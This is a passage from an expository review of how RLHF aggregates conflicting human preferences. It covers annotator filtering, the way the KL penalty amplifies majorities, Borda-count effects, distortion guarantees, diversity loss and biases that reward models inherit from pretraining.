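Ignoring reliability also harms the model, because careless labels teach it patterns that nobody wanted, and treating a three-to-two vote as unanimous trains it to be too certain. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, tested a remedy on 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. They used the Dawid-Skene method to infer the preferred response in each pair, left out pairs it classified as ties, and gave less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagreed.

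Most test results improved, but some were slightly worse. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, one version of Meta's Llama 3 went from beating an older GPT-4 model in 43.7 percent of cases to 46.6 percent, while a version of Qwen 2.5 fell from 78.2 to 77.1 percent. Reducing the weight of disputed pairs helped on Arena-Hard only when the researchers also inferred the labels from reliability, so caution about close votes does not fully explain the gain.

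The set of training examples also became narrower, because the share of pairs treated as ties and left out rose from 12 to 29 percent. Huang and colleagues regard these pairs as noise, but they could easily include pairs on which groups of people hold different values. Annotators who had labelled only a few pairs often received very low scores because there was too little data to judge them, which puts newcomers at a disadvantage. The tests compared the models' answers with those of GPT-4, so they didn't measure whether the low-scoring annotators liked the new model less.

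Developers may be able to predict the majority's label well without discarding dissent. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) trained one model with a separate output for each annotator. On seven tasks in recognising hate speech or emotions, it predicted the majority's label at least as well as a model trained only on majority votes. It also predicted which annotators would disagree. The researchers point out that majority labels can contradict each other when different people judge similar texts, even if every annotator is consistent.

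### Consistency as an alternative test

A developer can instead check whether annotators agree with themselves. Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024), in *ARTICLE*, gave a language model ten of an annotator's judgements about offensive comments and asked it to predict the rest. They treated annotators as unreliable if the predictions were poor. An annotator can pass this test with a coherent view that nobody else in the pool shares.

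The test and CrowdTruth, which scores annotators on agreement, flag largely different people. Of the annotators flagged by either method, 35 to 40 percent were flagged by both in one dataset and 16 to 20 percent in the other. The test's own lists, made with different language models, overlapped by at least 60 percent.

However, this test can remove many more people than Fleisig and colleagues found safe. At the threshold that Dutta and colleagues favoured, it removed about 30 percent of annotators from one dataset and 45 percent from the other, and it generally kept Democrats at the highest rates. The language model may also be worse at predicting some people's answers, for example because their reasoning draws on a dialect or culture that it handles poorly. A spammer who gives the same answer every time, however, may be very easy to predict.

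### Labels without a stable preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some labels do not express a preference at all. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in the PRISM data that the same participant had rated. In 20 percent of these pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant said "Hello" on three occasions, received the same friendly greeting each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers then examined 44 cases in which the prompt, model and response were identical but the ratings differed by 15 points or more. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference and 14 reflected a preference formed on the spot.

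Some of these changes may simply arise because PRISM participants rated opening responses from several models together, so a greeting's rating could depend on the others shown with it. Inconsistent choices can also be informative. Someone who prefers one response three times out of four has a weak preference, which a reward model can reasonably learn.

Removing inconsistent people can also shift the result in one direction. In a second dataset, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the least consistent annotators, the majority's verdict changed for 18.6 percent of the prompts. They take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the labels. But someone who rates nearly everything as very harmful has little room to be inconsistent,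 so filtering might keep stricter raters without keeping more thoughtful ones. Nobody knows whether such filtering produces a better reward model. Annotators' backgrounds and personalities predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't avoid it by recruiting a different type of person.

A consistent annotator may still be answering a different question from the one the developer meant to ask. When asked which response is more helpful, one person may consistently choose the more informative answer and another the more comforting one. Both have real preferences, but they may disagree about what "helpful" means and not about how a chatbot should behave. To find out, the developer would have to ask them what they meant.

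## From many judgements to one reward: how a majority becomes nearly everything

Standard RLHF turns annotators' choices into one score for each response, then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Under idealised conditions, responses preferred by 60 percent of annotators can end up making up about 98 percent of the model's output.

### From comparisons to scores

Developers usually fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that relates scores to the results of pairwise contests. If responses *a* and *b* have scores *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*), the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers *a* is

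P(*a* over *b*) = *e*^*r*(*a*) / (*e*^*r*(*a*) + *e*^*r*(*b*)).

The odds in favour of *a* are therefore *e*^(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), so only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores mean an even split, and a gap of 1 means about 73 percent prefer *a*.

The developer pools everyone's comparisons, without distinguishing between annotators, and looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. With two responses and plenty of data, the best scores reproduce the observed split. If a share *p* of annotators prefers response *a*, the gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 1.39 for an 80 to 20 split and 0.41 for 60 to 40. The scores still reflect the minority's views at this point, because the size of the gap shows what share of annotators disagreed.

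### How the penalty sharpens a majority

The loss comes in the next step, when the developer trains the language model to maximise

(average of *r*(*y*)) − *β* × KL(*π*, *π*₀).

Here *π*(*y*) is the probability that the trained model gives response *y* to a prompt, and *π*₀(*y*) is the same probability for the starting model. The average is over the responses the trained model produces. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)) over those responses. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they move apart. The penalty discourages the model from drifting towards strange text that the reward model scores too highly, and *β* sets its size. (This *β* is the inverse of the one in Shapira and colleagues' formula, where a larger *β* meant stronger training.)

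To find the best *π*, imagine moving a little probability from *b* to *a*. The average reward rises in proportion to *r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*). The penalty rises in proportion to *β* times the difference between ln(*π*(*a*)/*π*₀(*a*)) and ln(*π*(*b*)/*π*₀(*b*)). At the optimum the two changes cancel out, which gives

*π*(*a*)/*π*(*b*) = *π*₀(*a*)/*π*₀(*b*) × *e*^((*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))/*β*).

From the Bradley–Terry fit, *e*^(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)) equals *p*/(1 − *p*). Substituting this gives the result that Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved:

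*π*(*a*)/*π*(*b*) = *π*₀(*a*)/*π*₀(*b*) × (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/*β*).

If the starting model gives both responses equally often, the trained model's odds are the population's odds raised to the power 1/*β*. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set *β* between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. With a neutral starting model, the minority's response gets these shares of the output:

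| Annotators who prefer it | *β* = 1 | *β* = 0.5 | *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 49% | 48% | 40% |
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 1.7% |
| 35% | 35% | 22% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 20% | 6% | 0.0001% |

For an 80 to 20 split, the odds of 4 to 1 become 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, so the model gives the majority's response 99.9999 percent of the time. For a 60 to 40 split, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives the minority's response 1.7 percent of the time. The penalty does little to prevent this because it is small compared with the gain in reward. Moving from an even split to always giving the 60 percent majority's response raises the average reward by 0.20 but adds a penalty of only 0.1 × ln 2, or 0.07.

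A single pass amplifies small skews from earlier stages in the same way. If screening annotators by agreement shrinks the minority by an eighth, from 40 to 35 percent of the pool, its share of the output falls by seven eighths, from 1.7 to 0.2 percent. If the starting model already gives the minority's response only 10 percent of the time, a 60 to 40 split among annotators also leaves that response with about 0.2 percent.

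The largest group's preference can dominate the output even if that group is not a majority. Slocum and colleagues extend the result to any number of responses, provided that Bradley–Terry scores describe people's choices. If four answers are the favourites of 30, 25, 25 and 20 percent of people, and *β* is 0.1, the first makes up about 75 percent of the output.

### Why pooled scores follow the Borda count

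With three or more responses, one score per response often cannot reproduce every pairwise split, so the fit has to compromise. Halpern and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the fit ranks responses by their average win rates. The best scores make each response's predicted win rate, averaged over all the comparisons, equal to its actual win rate. A higher score also always means a higher predicted win rate against the same alternatives, so the order of the scores matches the order of the average win rates. Voting theorists call this way of ranking the Borda count.

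The Borda count can choose a response even when most people prefer another one. Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. The developer collects equal numbers of comparisons for each pair. A wins 60 percent of its comparisons. B wins 40 percent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, which is 70 percent overall, so B gets the highest score. With a neutral starting model and *β* = 0.1, B makes up about 95 percent of the output, although most people prefer A to B.

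If the developer had never shown answer C, A would have taken 98 percent. Including C changed which of the other two answers the finished model gives, even though the model almost never gives C itself. Adding paraphrases of C would raise B's win rate further. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk for language models, because the candidate responses usually come from a model that produces many versions of the same few answers. They describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but the developer has to decide how to measure similarity.

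This rule favours answers that are acceptable to many people over those with strong supporters and strong opponents. That may be desirable for a sensitive question, but it can also make answers bland. The rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, if A's supporters all falsely marked C above B, B's win rate would fall to 40 percent and A would win. They would need to know which answer was A's main rival. Paid annotators rarely know this, but an organised group of voters on a public site might.

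Some developers use majority votes to reduce several people's judgements to one label before fitting the reward model. In the example, A would then win, because a majority prefers it to each of the others. But a 60 to 40 split gets the same label as unanimous agreement, so the minority's judgements are missing from the reward model's training data before the penalty has any effect.

Another problem is that real reward models calculate scores from features that responses share, so changing one response's score changes others. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They constructed cases in which every annotator prefers one response to another but the best-fitting scores rank the two in the opposite order. These cases show that the failure is possible, but they don't show that it is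 common.

### Hidden groups

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed what the Borda count means when annotators differ in ways the data do not record. They imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on applying to college. Users say whether they want information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80 percent of users come from high-income families and find the information slightly annoying, while the other 20 percent need it to judge whether they can afford to go.

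If the information is worth −1 to each high-income user and +20 to each low-income user, including it benefits users by 3.2 on average. But a comparison records only which answer someone prefers, so the data contain an 80 to 20 split against including it. With *β* = 0.1 and a neutral starting model, about one answer in a million would mention the grant. A low-income student could still get the information by asking about the grant, because that is a different prompt with its own preferences, but they would need to know already that the grant existed.

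Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, however many there are. They also warn that giving weight to strong feelings could let a small group with extreme preferences decide the outcome.

The hidden difference can also lie in the instructions annotators receive. In a dataset from Anthropic, some annotators chose the more helpful response and others chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each set of labels and on both together. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7 percent of the prompts, compared with 52.4 percent for the helpfulness model and 25.1 percent for the combined model.

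Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that people, or instructions, disagree. When the researchers judged responses by the bottom of the range, one version scored the harmful answer higher for only 13.4 percent of the prompts. It correctly predicted which response annotators found more helpful 66.2 percent of the time, compared with 68.2 percent for the ordinary combined model. Judging by the bottom of the range suits safety, where one serious objection may be enough to rule out an answer. It would not help the students, because an answer that most users slightly dislike and a few badly need also has a wide range.

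### Preference collapse and two remedies

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call it preference collapse when a trained model almost entirely ignores minority preferences. In their simplest example, 51 percent of annotators prefer one response and 49 percent the other. Training on reward alone makes the model give the first response every time. By the formula above, adding a penalty with *β* = 0.1 would reduce that to 60 percent of the time, but with *β* = 0.01 it would still be 98 percent. The bias remains even if the reward model captures the annotators' preferences perfectly, so a representative pool of annotators and more data would not be enough to remove it.

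Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for variety. The bonus is the entropy, the average of −ln *π*(*y*), which is highest when the model spreads its output evenly over many responses. The best *π*(*y*) is then proportional to *e*^*r*(*y*), which for two responses is the Bradley–Terry split. If annotators split 51 to 49 between two responses, the model produces them in the same ratio, whatever the starting model's probabilities were.

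However, the starting model also kept the text fluent. Because their objective removes it, Xiao and colleagues apply their method only to responses that resemble natural language. They measured the remaining mismatch between each trained model and the proportions implied by its reward model, with zero meaning a perfect match. Compared with standard RLHF, the mismatch fell from 2.23 to 1.57 in a version of Meta's Llama 2 and from 1.16 to 0.68 in a smaller model, OPT, so most of it remained. Matching the reward model also doesn't add the preferences of people who were left out of the annotator pool.

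Slocum and colleagues keep the starting model but split the KL penalty into its two terms, one that penalises text the starting model is unlikely to produce and one that rewards variety. Standard RLHF weights both terms by *β*. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives variety a separate weight, *α*, which raises the population's odds to the power 1/*α* instead of 1/*β*. For a 60 to 40 split and a neutral starting model, the minority's share of the output is 1.7 percent with *α* = 0.1, 12 percent with *α* = 0.2, 27 percent with *α* = 0.4 and the full 40 percent with *α* = 1.

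The researchers compared Soft Preference Learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model but has the same ideal result as RLHF. In stories about a doctor, the DPO model often gave the doctor the same name. Developers can make output more varied by raising the temperature, but the text soon turns into nonsense. Soft Preference Learning balanced variety and quality better on all nine combinations of measures they tried.

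Variety helped on hard mathematics problems, where a model can make many attempts and needs only one to succeed. On the hardest school-level problems, the new method needed 84 attempts to match the success rate that DPO reached with 128. But DPO did best on easy and medium problems. The quality of ordinary responses also fell as *α* rose, and the method worked best well below *α* = 1, the setting that would reproduce people's preferences in proportion. Most of the tests measured how much the responses varied, not whether the mix matched the split among annotators.

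### The case for following the majority

If annotators disagree because they make mistakes, turning a 60 percent majority into nearly 100 percent is an improvement. Suppose one of two answers is better, and each annotator picks it 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. A majority of 101 annotators will then be right about 98 percent of the time. A model that gave the worse answer in 40 percent of cases would be copying the annotators' errors. Slocum and colleagues suspect that much of the disagreement in the Anthropic data they used is noise, and they offer this as a possible reason why quality fell at high values of *α*.

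Siththaranjan and colleagues support part of this defence. They prove that if individual differences work like random errors with the same spread for every response, the pooled scores rank responses by their average value to people. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because disagreement there is concentrated on one topic and follows income.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that disagreement often reflects real differences in what people want. Someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and style would get a model that suits them badly in all three. Annotators may also disagree because they are indifferent. If they split evenly over two synonyms, neither choice is a mistake and no group loses out, but a model that always uses the same word makes everyone's writing more alike.

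One comparison per person cannot distinguish these cases, because an even split could come from people who don't care or from two groups that care strongly. Asking the same people again would help. If they often reverse their choice, as some PRISM participants did with their ratings, the split is probably due to noise or indifference. If they keep choosing the same side, the disagreement is probably real. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the different types of annotator in a population.

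Even when the disagreement is real, following the majority can satisfy more people than copying the population's proportions. If 60 percent of users prefer one response, 40 percent prefer another, and everyone cares equally, always giving the first response satisfies 60 percent of users. Giving each response as often as users prefer it satisfies only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 percent, because many users get the response the other group prefers. Proportional output does have other advantages, such as exposing users to more than one view. If the model can distinguish the two groups, it can satisfy more users than either approach by giving each person the response they prefer.

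### How much average welfare can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses distortion, a measure from voting theory, to assess how far RLHF can fall short of the model that would benefit users most on average. Each user gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each response. Distortion is the highest average benefit any model could achieve divided by the average benefit the trained model achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that users could get as little as half the best possible average benefit.

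The bounds depend on how closely people's choices follow their interests. In the model that Gölz and colleagues use, a person for whom response *a* is worth *d* more than *b* has odds of *e*^(*ηd*) to 1 of choosing it. A larger *η* (eta) means more reliable choices. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(*η*/2) × (1 + *e*^−*η*)/(1 − *e*^−*η*).

This is 1.08 for *η* = 1 and 2.5 for *η* = 5. More reliable choices make the worst case worse because people with weak preferences choose inconsistently, and the amount of inconsistency shows how much they care. When everyone chooses reliably, someone with a slight preference looks the same as someone with a great deal at stake.

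Gölz and colleagues found that RLHF can do considerably worse than this limit. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, its distortion is at least about *η* when *η* is large, which is twice the minimum. When the trained model has to stay close to the starting model, the distortion can grow exponentially with *η*. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit in both settings. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons, without relying on a single score.

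Nash learning can still cause preference collapse, however. When one response beats every other by majority, the method gives that response every time unless a penalty prevents this, so a 60 to 40 split becomes 100 to 0. It spreads its output across responses only when majorities form a cycle, in which most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. A method can therefore have the best possible guarantee for average welfare and still never give the response a minority prefers.

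Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), traced the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses that annotators compared and those that the starting model tends to produce. When the two sets match, a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. In one typical setting where they don't match, the distortion grows roughly in proportion to *η* × *B*, where *B* measures the size of the mismatch. If no response is more than 20 times as common in one set as in the other, *B* is about 3.

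Nika Haghtalab worked on both papers, and the second narrows the first one's warning more than it contradicts it. Under the second paper's results, a developer who collects comparisons of the starting model's own responses has a much better guarantee than one who reuses comparisons of very different text. But both papers are about average benefit, so neither guarantees that any particular group benefits. A model that always sides with an 80 percent majority can score well on average while the other 20 percent get little from it.

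*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to groups. Its method uses information about a user, such as account settings, to give different groups different mixes of responses. With enough data, the limit that Gölz and colleagues found for the whole population then holds for every listed group at once, even if the groups overlap. Each group's benchmark is the best single mix of responses for its own members. If almost everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the model can give it without moving too far from its starting point, the group's distortion approaches 1.

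Brodkey and colleagues tested this with people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. The worst-off group got about 93 percent of the benefit it could have had (an average distortion of 1.08), compared with about 78 percent under Nash learning (1.28). Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than answering open-ended questions. The developer must also list the groups in advance and know who belongs to them, and small groups need proportionally more data. The students in the Pell Grant example would benefit only if the chatbot had some indication of their families' income.

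### Where the 1/*β* result may not hold

The 1/*β* formula describes the optimum of the training objective, but real training may stop well short of it. Xiao and colleagues note that OpenAI appears to have used early stopping, which ends training before that point. This should leave the minority with more than the formula predicts. But they point out that stopping early only leaves the model partway towards a target that is still biased. The result then depends on the starting model and on when the developer stops, not on how many people hold each view.

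Other parts of training also affect how varied the output is. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three series of Olmo 3 models, whose developers release a copy from every stage. Two of the series went through the same sequence of fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, but with different data. Across 15 tasks, a method's effect on diversity depended on the data the models had learned from earlier. The loss of diversity in a finished model therefore doesn't directly measure 1/*β*.

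For tasks with checkable answers, a program provides the reward instead of a pool of annotators. If a mathematics problem has one correct solution, a model should give it every time. Developers of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, have often dropped the KL penalty, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that without this penalty, and with the same reward for every correct response, any mix of correct responses is equally good under the objective, including a mix that contains only one.

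Variety can still disappear in practice. In small simulations with a penalty, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded very simple language models only for valid outputs. From all eight random starting points, almost all of the outputs became valid, but their variety fell towards zero. These models were too simple to produce the full range of valid outputs without also producing many invalid ones, a limitation that may matter less for large models. Variety could also disappear when a program checks only part of what matters. For example, a program can test whether code runs correctly, but programmers also disagree about style. Training could settle on one style without anyone having compared the alternatives.

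## How earlier models shape later ones

Developers use existing language models to build new ones. An existing model may write the responses that annotators compare, or replace the annotators and label the preference data itself. A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. Model output also ends up on the web, where crawlers can collect it for later pretraining. Each of these routes can pass on tendencies that no annotator chose.

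### Choosing between similar answers

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all the candidate responses are secular, a religious annotator still has to pick one, perhaps the warmest or the shortest. The data then record a preference about warmth or length, but not the annotator's preference for a religious answer. Recruiting more religious annotators would not help, because they too could choose only among secular responses.

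The example comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study that tested how often this happens. The study used two scales that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and openness to social change. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy and tolerance.

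The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India), matched to the national population. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help with stage fright, and chose among four short answers written by Meta's Llama 3.3. One was the model's default answer. The researchers prompted the model for the other three and selected them by hand, so that two leaned toward opposite ends of a value scale and one was balanced. An answer scored 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if balanced and 0 if traditional or survival-oriented. A person's score on each scale was the average score of the answers they chose.

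In every country, people's scores varied widely on both scales. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely and used GPT-4o to compare each answer with the balanced one. In English, almost all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41 percent of people's scores were at least as high as the lowest model scores on both scales. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

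The models don't necessarily fail the other 59 percent, because the main analysis left out every case in which a participant picked Llama's default answer. Zhang and colleagues excluded these cases because the default usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave that side two of the four options. But participants picked the default 61 percent of the time in the United States and 35 to 53 percent of the time elsewhere, compared with 25 percent for random choice. Many people evidently liked the sort of answer that models already give, at least to everyday prompts that someone else had written. When the researchers included these choices, the scores shifted towards self-expression, but a substantial group in each country still leaned towards survival values, and people remained evenly spread between traditional and secular-rational values.

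### Negatively correlated sampling

Developers usually generate candidate responses independently, by giving a model the same prompt several times. Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four responses this way. Averaged across models, only 15 percent of the sets included a traditional response, and 30 percent included a survival-oriented one.

Drawing more responses is inefficient. If each response has a chance *q* of being traditional, a set of four includes at least one traditional response with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)⁴. A result of 15 percent implies that *q* is about 4 percent, so a developer would need about 23 responses for a 60 percent chance of getting a traditional one. Raising the temperature did not reliably help either, because more random wording does not necessarily express different values.

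Negatively correlated sampling makes a response less likely once the set contains a similar one. Zhang and colleagues did this by asking one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets containing a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share containing a survival-oriented answer rose from 30 to 53 percent, although the prompt named neither value. The models could write such answers but rarely did so by default.

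To test whether wider coverage helps a model learn, the researchers had GPT-4o compare responses to prompts from the PRISM data and label as preferred the one that better matched a chosen value. They then trained Llama models on these labels. When the candidate responses were drawn independently, the trained models expressed the value better than the original models only about half the time, so training had almost no effect, even with candidates from 21 different models. When the candidates were negatively correlated and came from a single model, the trained models won about 70 to 90 percent of the time. Because GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the results, the test shows that the preference became learnable but doesn't show whether people liked the new models.

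Meta used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the same responses for 2,582 of the prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on each of those prompts.

The method still depends on how the model represents diverse values. Even with it, 40 percent of the sets had no traditional answer and 47 percent had no survival-oriented one, and views the model represents poorly may remain absent. The method could also weaken the best guarantees for average welfare under RLHF, described in the previous section, because they require candidates that resemble the starting model's usual output and this method deliberately makes them differ. The mismatch seems modest here, since traditional answers would rise from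 about 4 percent of candidates to at least 15 percent.

### How similar are different models?

Using 21 models instead of one barely helped in that experiment, which suggests that the models' answers were very similar. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured such similarity with 100 open-ended questions based on real users' prompts. They collected 50 answers to each question from each of 25 models and turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two embeddings have a similarity of 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if the texts are unrelated. A single model's answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two models from the Chinese company Alibaba gave identical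 answers.

These numbers make the convergence look larger than it is. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that the original study compared them only with answers to unrelated questions, which have a similarity of about 0.11. Two answers to the same question share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ, as when one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs have a typical similarity of about 0.7, and that 20 to 32 percent of them exceed 0.8. In the original study, 61 percent of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models' answers do converge, but they pass 0.8 only two or three times as often as answers with different ideas.

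The original study also didn't compare models with people, who have likened time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues found that metaphor in 90 percent of the responses they examined from the original models and in 80.5 percent of those they collected from 15 newer models. Without knowing how often people use it, we can't tell whether models use it more often than people do or about as often.

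Similarity between models' answers is also weak evidence that models inherit those answers from one another. The models may have learned from the same web pages, been through similar training, or imitated text that other models wrote, and Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open. Whatever the cause, adding more models when collecting preference data does not guarantee a wider choice of answers.

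### Models in place of annotators

A language model can label preference data far more cheaply than people can. In UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, several models wrote the responses and GPT-4 judged them. When one model does all the judging, its tendencies have the influence that would otherwise be spread across many annotators.

Jiang and colleagues tested how well automatic ratings match human ones. They collected 25 people's judgements of each response or pair of responses, and compared them with the scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four models prompted to act as judges. The automatic scores matched people's average ratings less closely when annotators disagreed or when the responses were about equally good. Part of this drop would occur even with a very good judge, because a little noise is enough to change the order of average ratings that are close together.

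A model judge that always picks the majority's preference hides how divided people are, just as majority-vote labels do. Running the judge again measures its consistency but doesn't show how many people disagree with it.

Model judges are more dependable when the question is specific. In Meta's study, GPT-4o was right 80 to 91 percent of the time about which of two hand-labelled answers better fitted a stated value. Developers could use models to identify each response's viewpoint and ask people which viewpoints they want. This would keep some of the savings without letting a model choose the values.

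### What a reward model inherits

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model, changing its output from next-word predictions to a single score, and training it on preference data. The reward model's scores can therefore depend on what the language model learned earlier as well as on what annotators chose.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies (more than 100,000 each) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models overvalued frequent tokens. A common word may therefore benefit both from appearing often in the language model's training data and from the reward model's bias towards it.

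Two reward models from the same developer had learned from the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom". In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was part of a wider pattern, using psychologists' lists of words about agency, such as success and skill, and communion, such as friendship and family. Across ten reward models and 27 positive prompts, the models built on Llama ranked agency words higher, and those built on Gemma ranked communion words higher. The original Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, before any preference training.

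The researchers then trained their own reward models from both starting points with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Overcoming most of the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons. After the same number, reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models remained far apart after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method was designed to preserve abilities of the original language model.

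One-word answers are a narrow test, since most preference data concern much longer text. But even a slight inherited lean can matter after reinforcement learning. Suppose annotators split evenly between two responses, but the reward model's starting point adds 0.1 to one score. With *β* = 0.1, the penalty setting from the previous section, reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of that response by *e*^(0.1/0.1), or about 2.7. It then makes up 73 percent of the output instead of half. If the language model in training comes from the same family as the reward model, it may already lean that way, which would increase the share further.

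### When people's picks become training data

Much of the model output on the web is there because someone liked it. For example, the image generator Midjourney shows users four images for each prompt and lets them enlarge their favourite. The public dataset JourneyDB collects these favourites. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if each new model trains only on the outputs people picked from the previous one.

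Give each response an appeal of *e*^*r*, where *r* is its Bradley–Terry score. If people choose from a very large number of candidates, then after each round

new share = old share × appeal / average appeal.

Suppose two responses start with equal shares of the output, and 60 percent of people would choose the first over the second in a direct comparison, making it 1.5 times as appealing. Each round multiplies its odds by 1.5. After ten rounds its odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and it makes up 98 percent of the output.

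Standard RLHF gives the same result for a 60 to 40 split with *β* = 0.1. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, with many candidates, *t* rounds of picking and retraining are equivalent to RLHF with *β* = 1/*t*. A population of users can therefore have the same effect as a deliberately built reward model.

With fewer candidates, the change is slower. If people choose between two, both candidates are often the same response, and the choice then makes no difference. Fresh data from outside the loop can stop the change before one response takes over. In the table, the fresh data always contain equal amounts of the two responses, and the figures show the more appealing response's share of the output:

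| Rounds | Many candidates, no fresh data | Two candidates, no fresh data | Many candidates, 10% fresh data | Many candidates, 50% fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55% | 59% | 55% |
| 3 | 77% | 65% | 72% | 58% |
| 10 | 98% | 89% | 86% | 59% |
| In the long run | 100% | 100% | 87% | 59% |

Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the theory with an image generator trained on small pictures from ten classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, using a program in place of users. When the program favoured aeroplanes, the model eventually produced almost nothing else. In another run, the program favoured any image that a classifier could identify confidently, whatever the class. The classes still became unequal in number, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. They stayed about equal when two thirds of the training data were real photographs.

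### Appeal or an early lead

In this loop, the more appealing response comes to dominate even if it starts with 10 percent of the output, reaching 86 percent after ten rounds and more than 99 percent after twenty. The starting shares affect how long this takes but not which response dominates, so the process compounds people's preferences without being path dependent.

If people come to prefer what they see more often, the process becomes path dependent, which is cumulative advantage in the strict sense. For example, if the more common of two responses has 1.5 times the appeal simply because people have grown used to it, a response that starts at 51 percent ends up with 98 percent after ten rounds, while the same response starting at 49 percent ends up with 2 percent.

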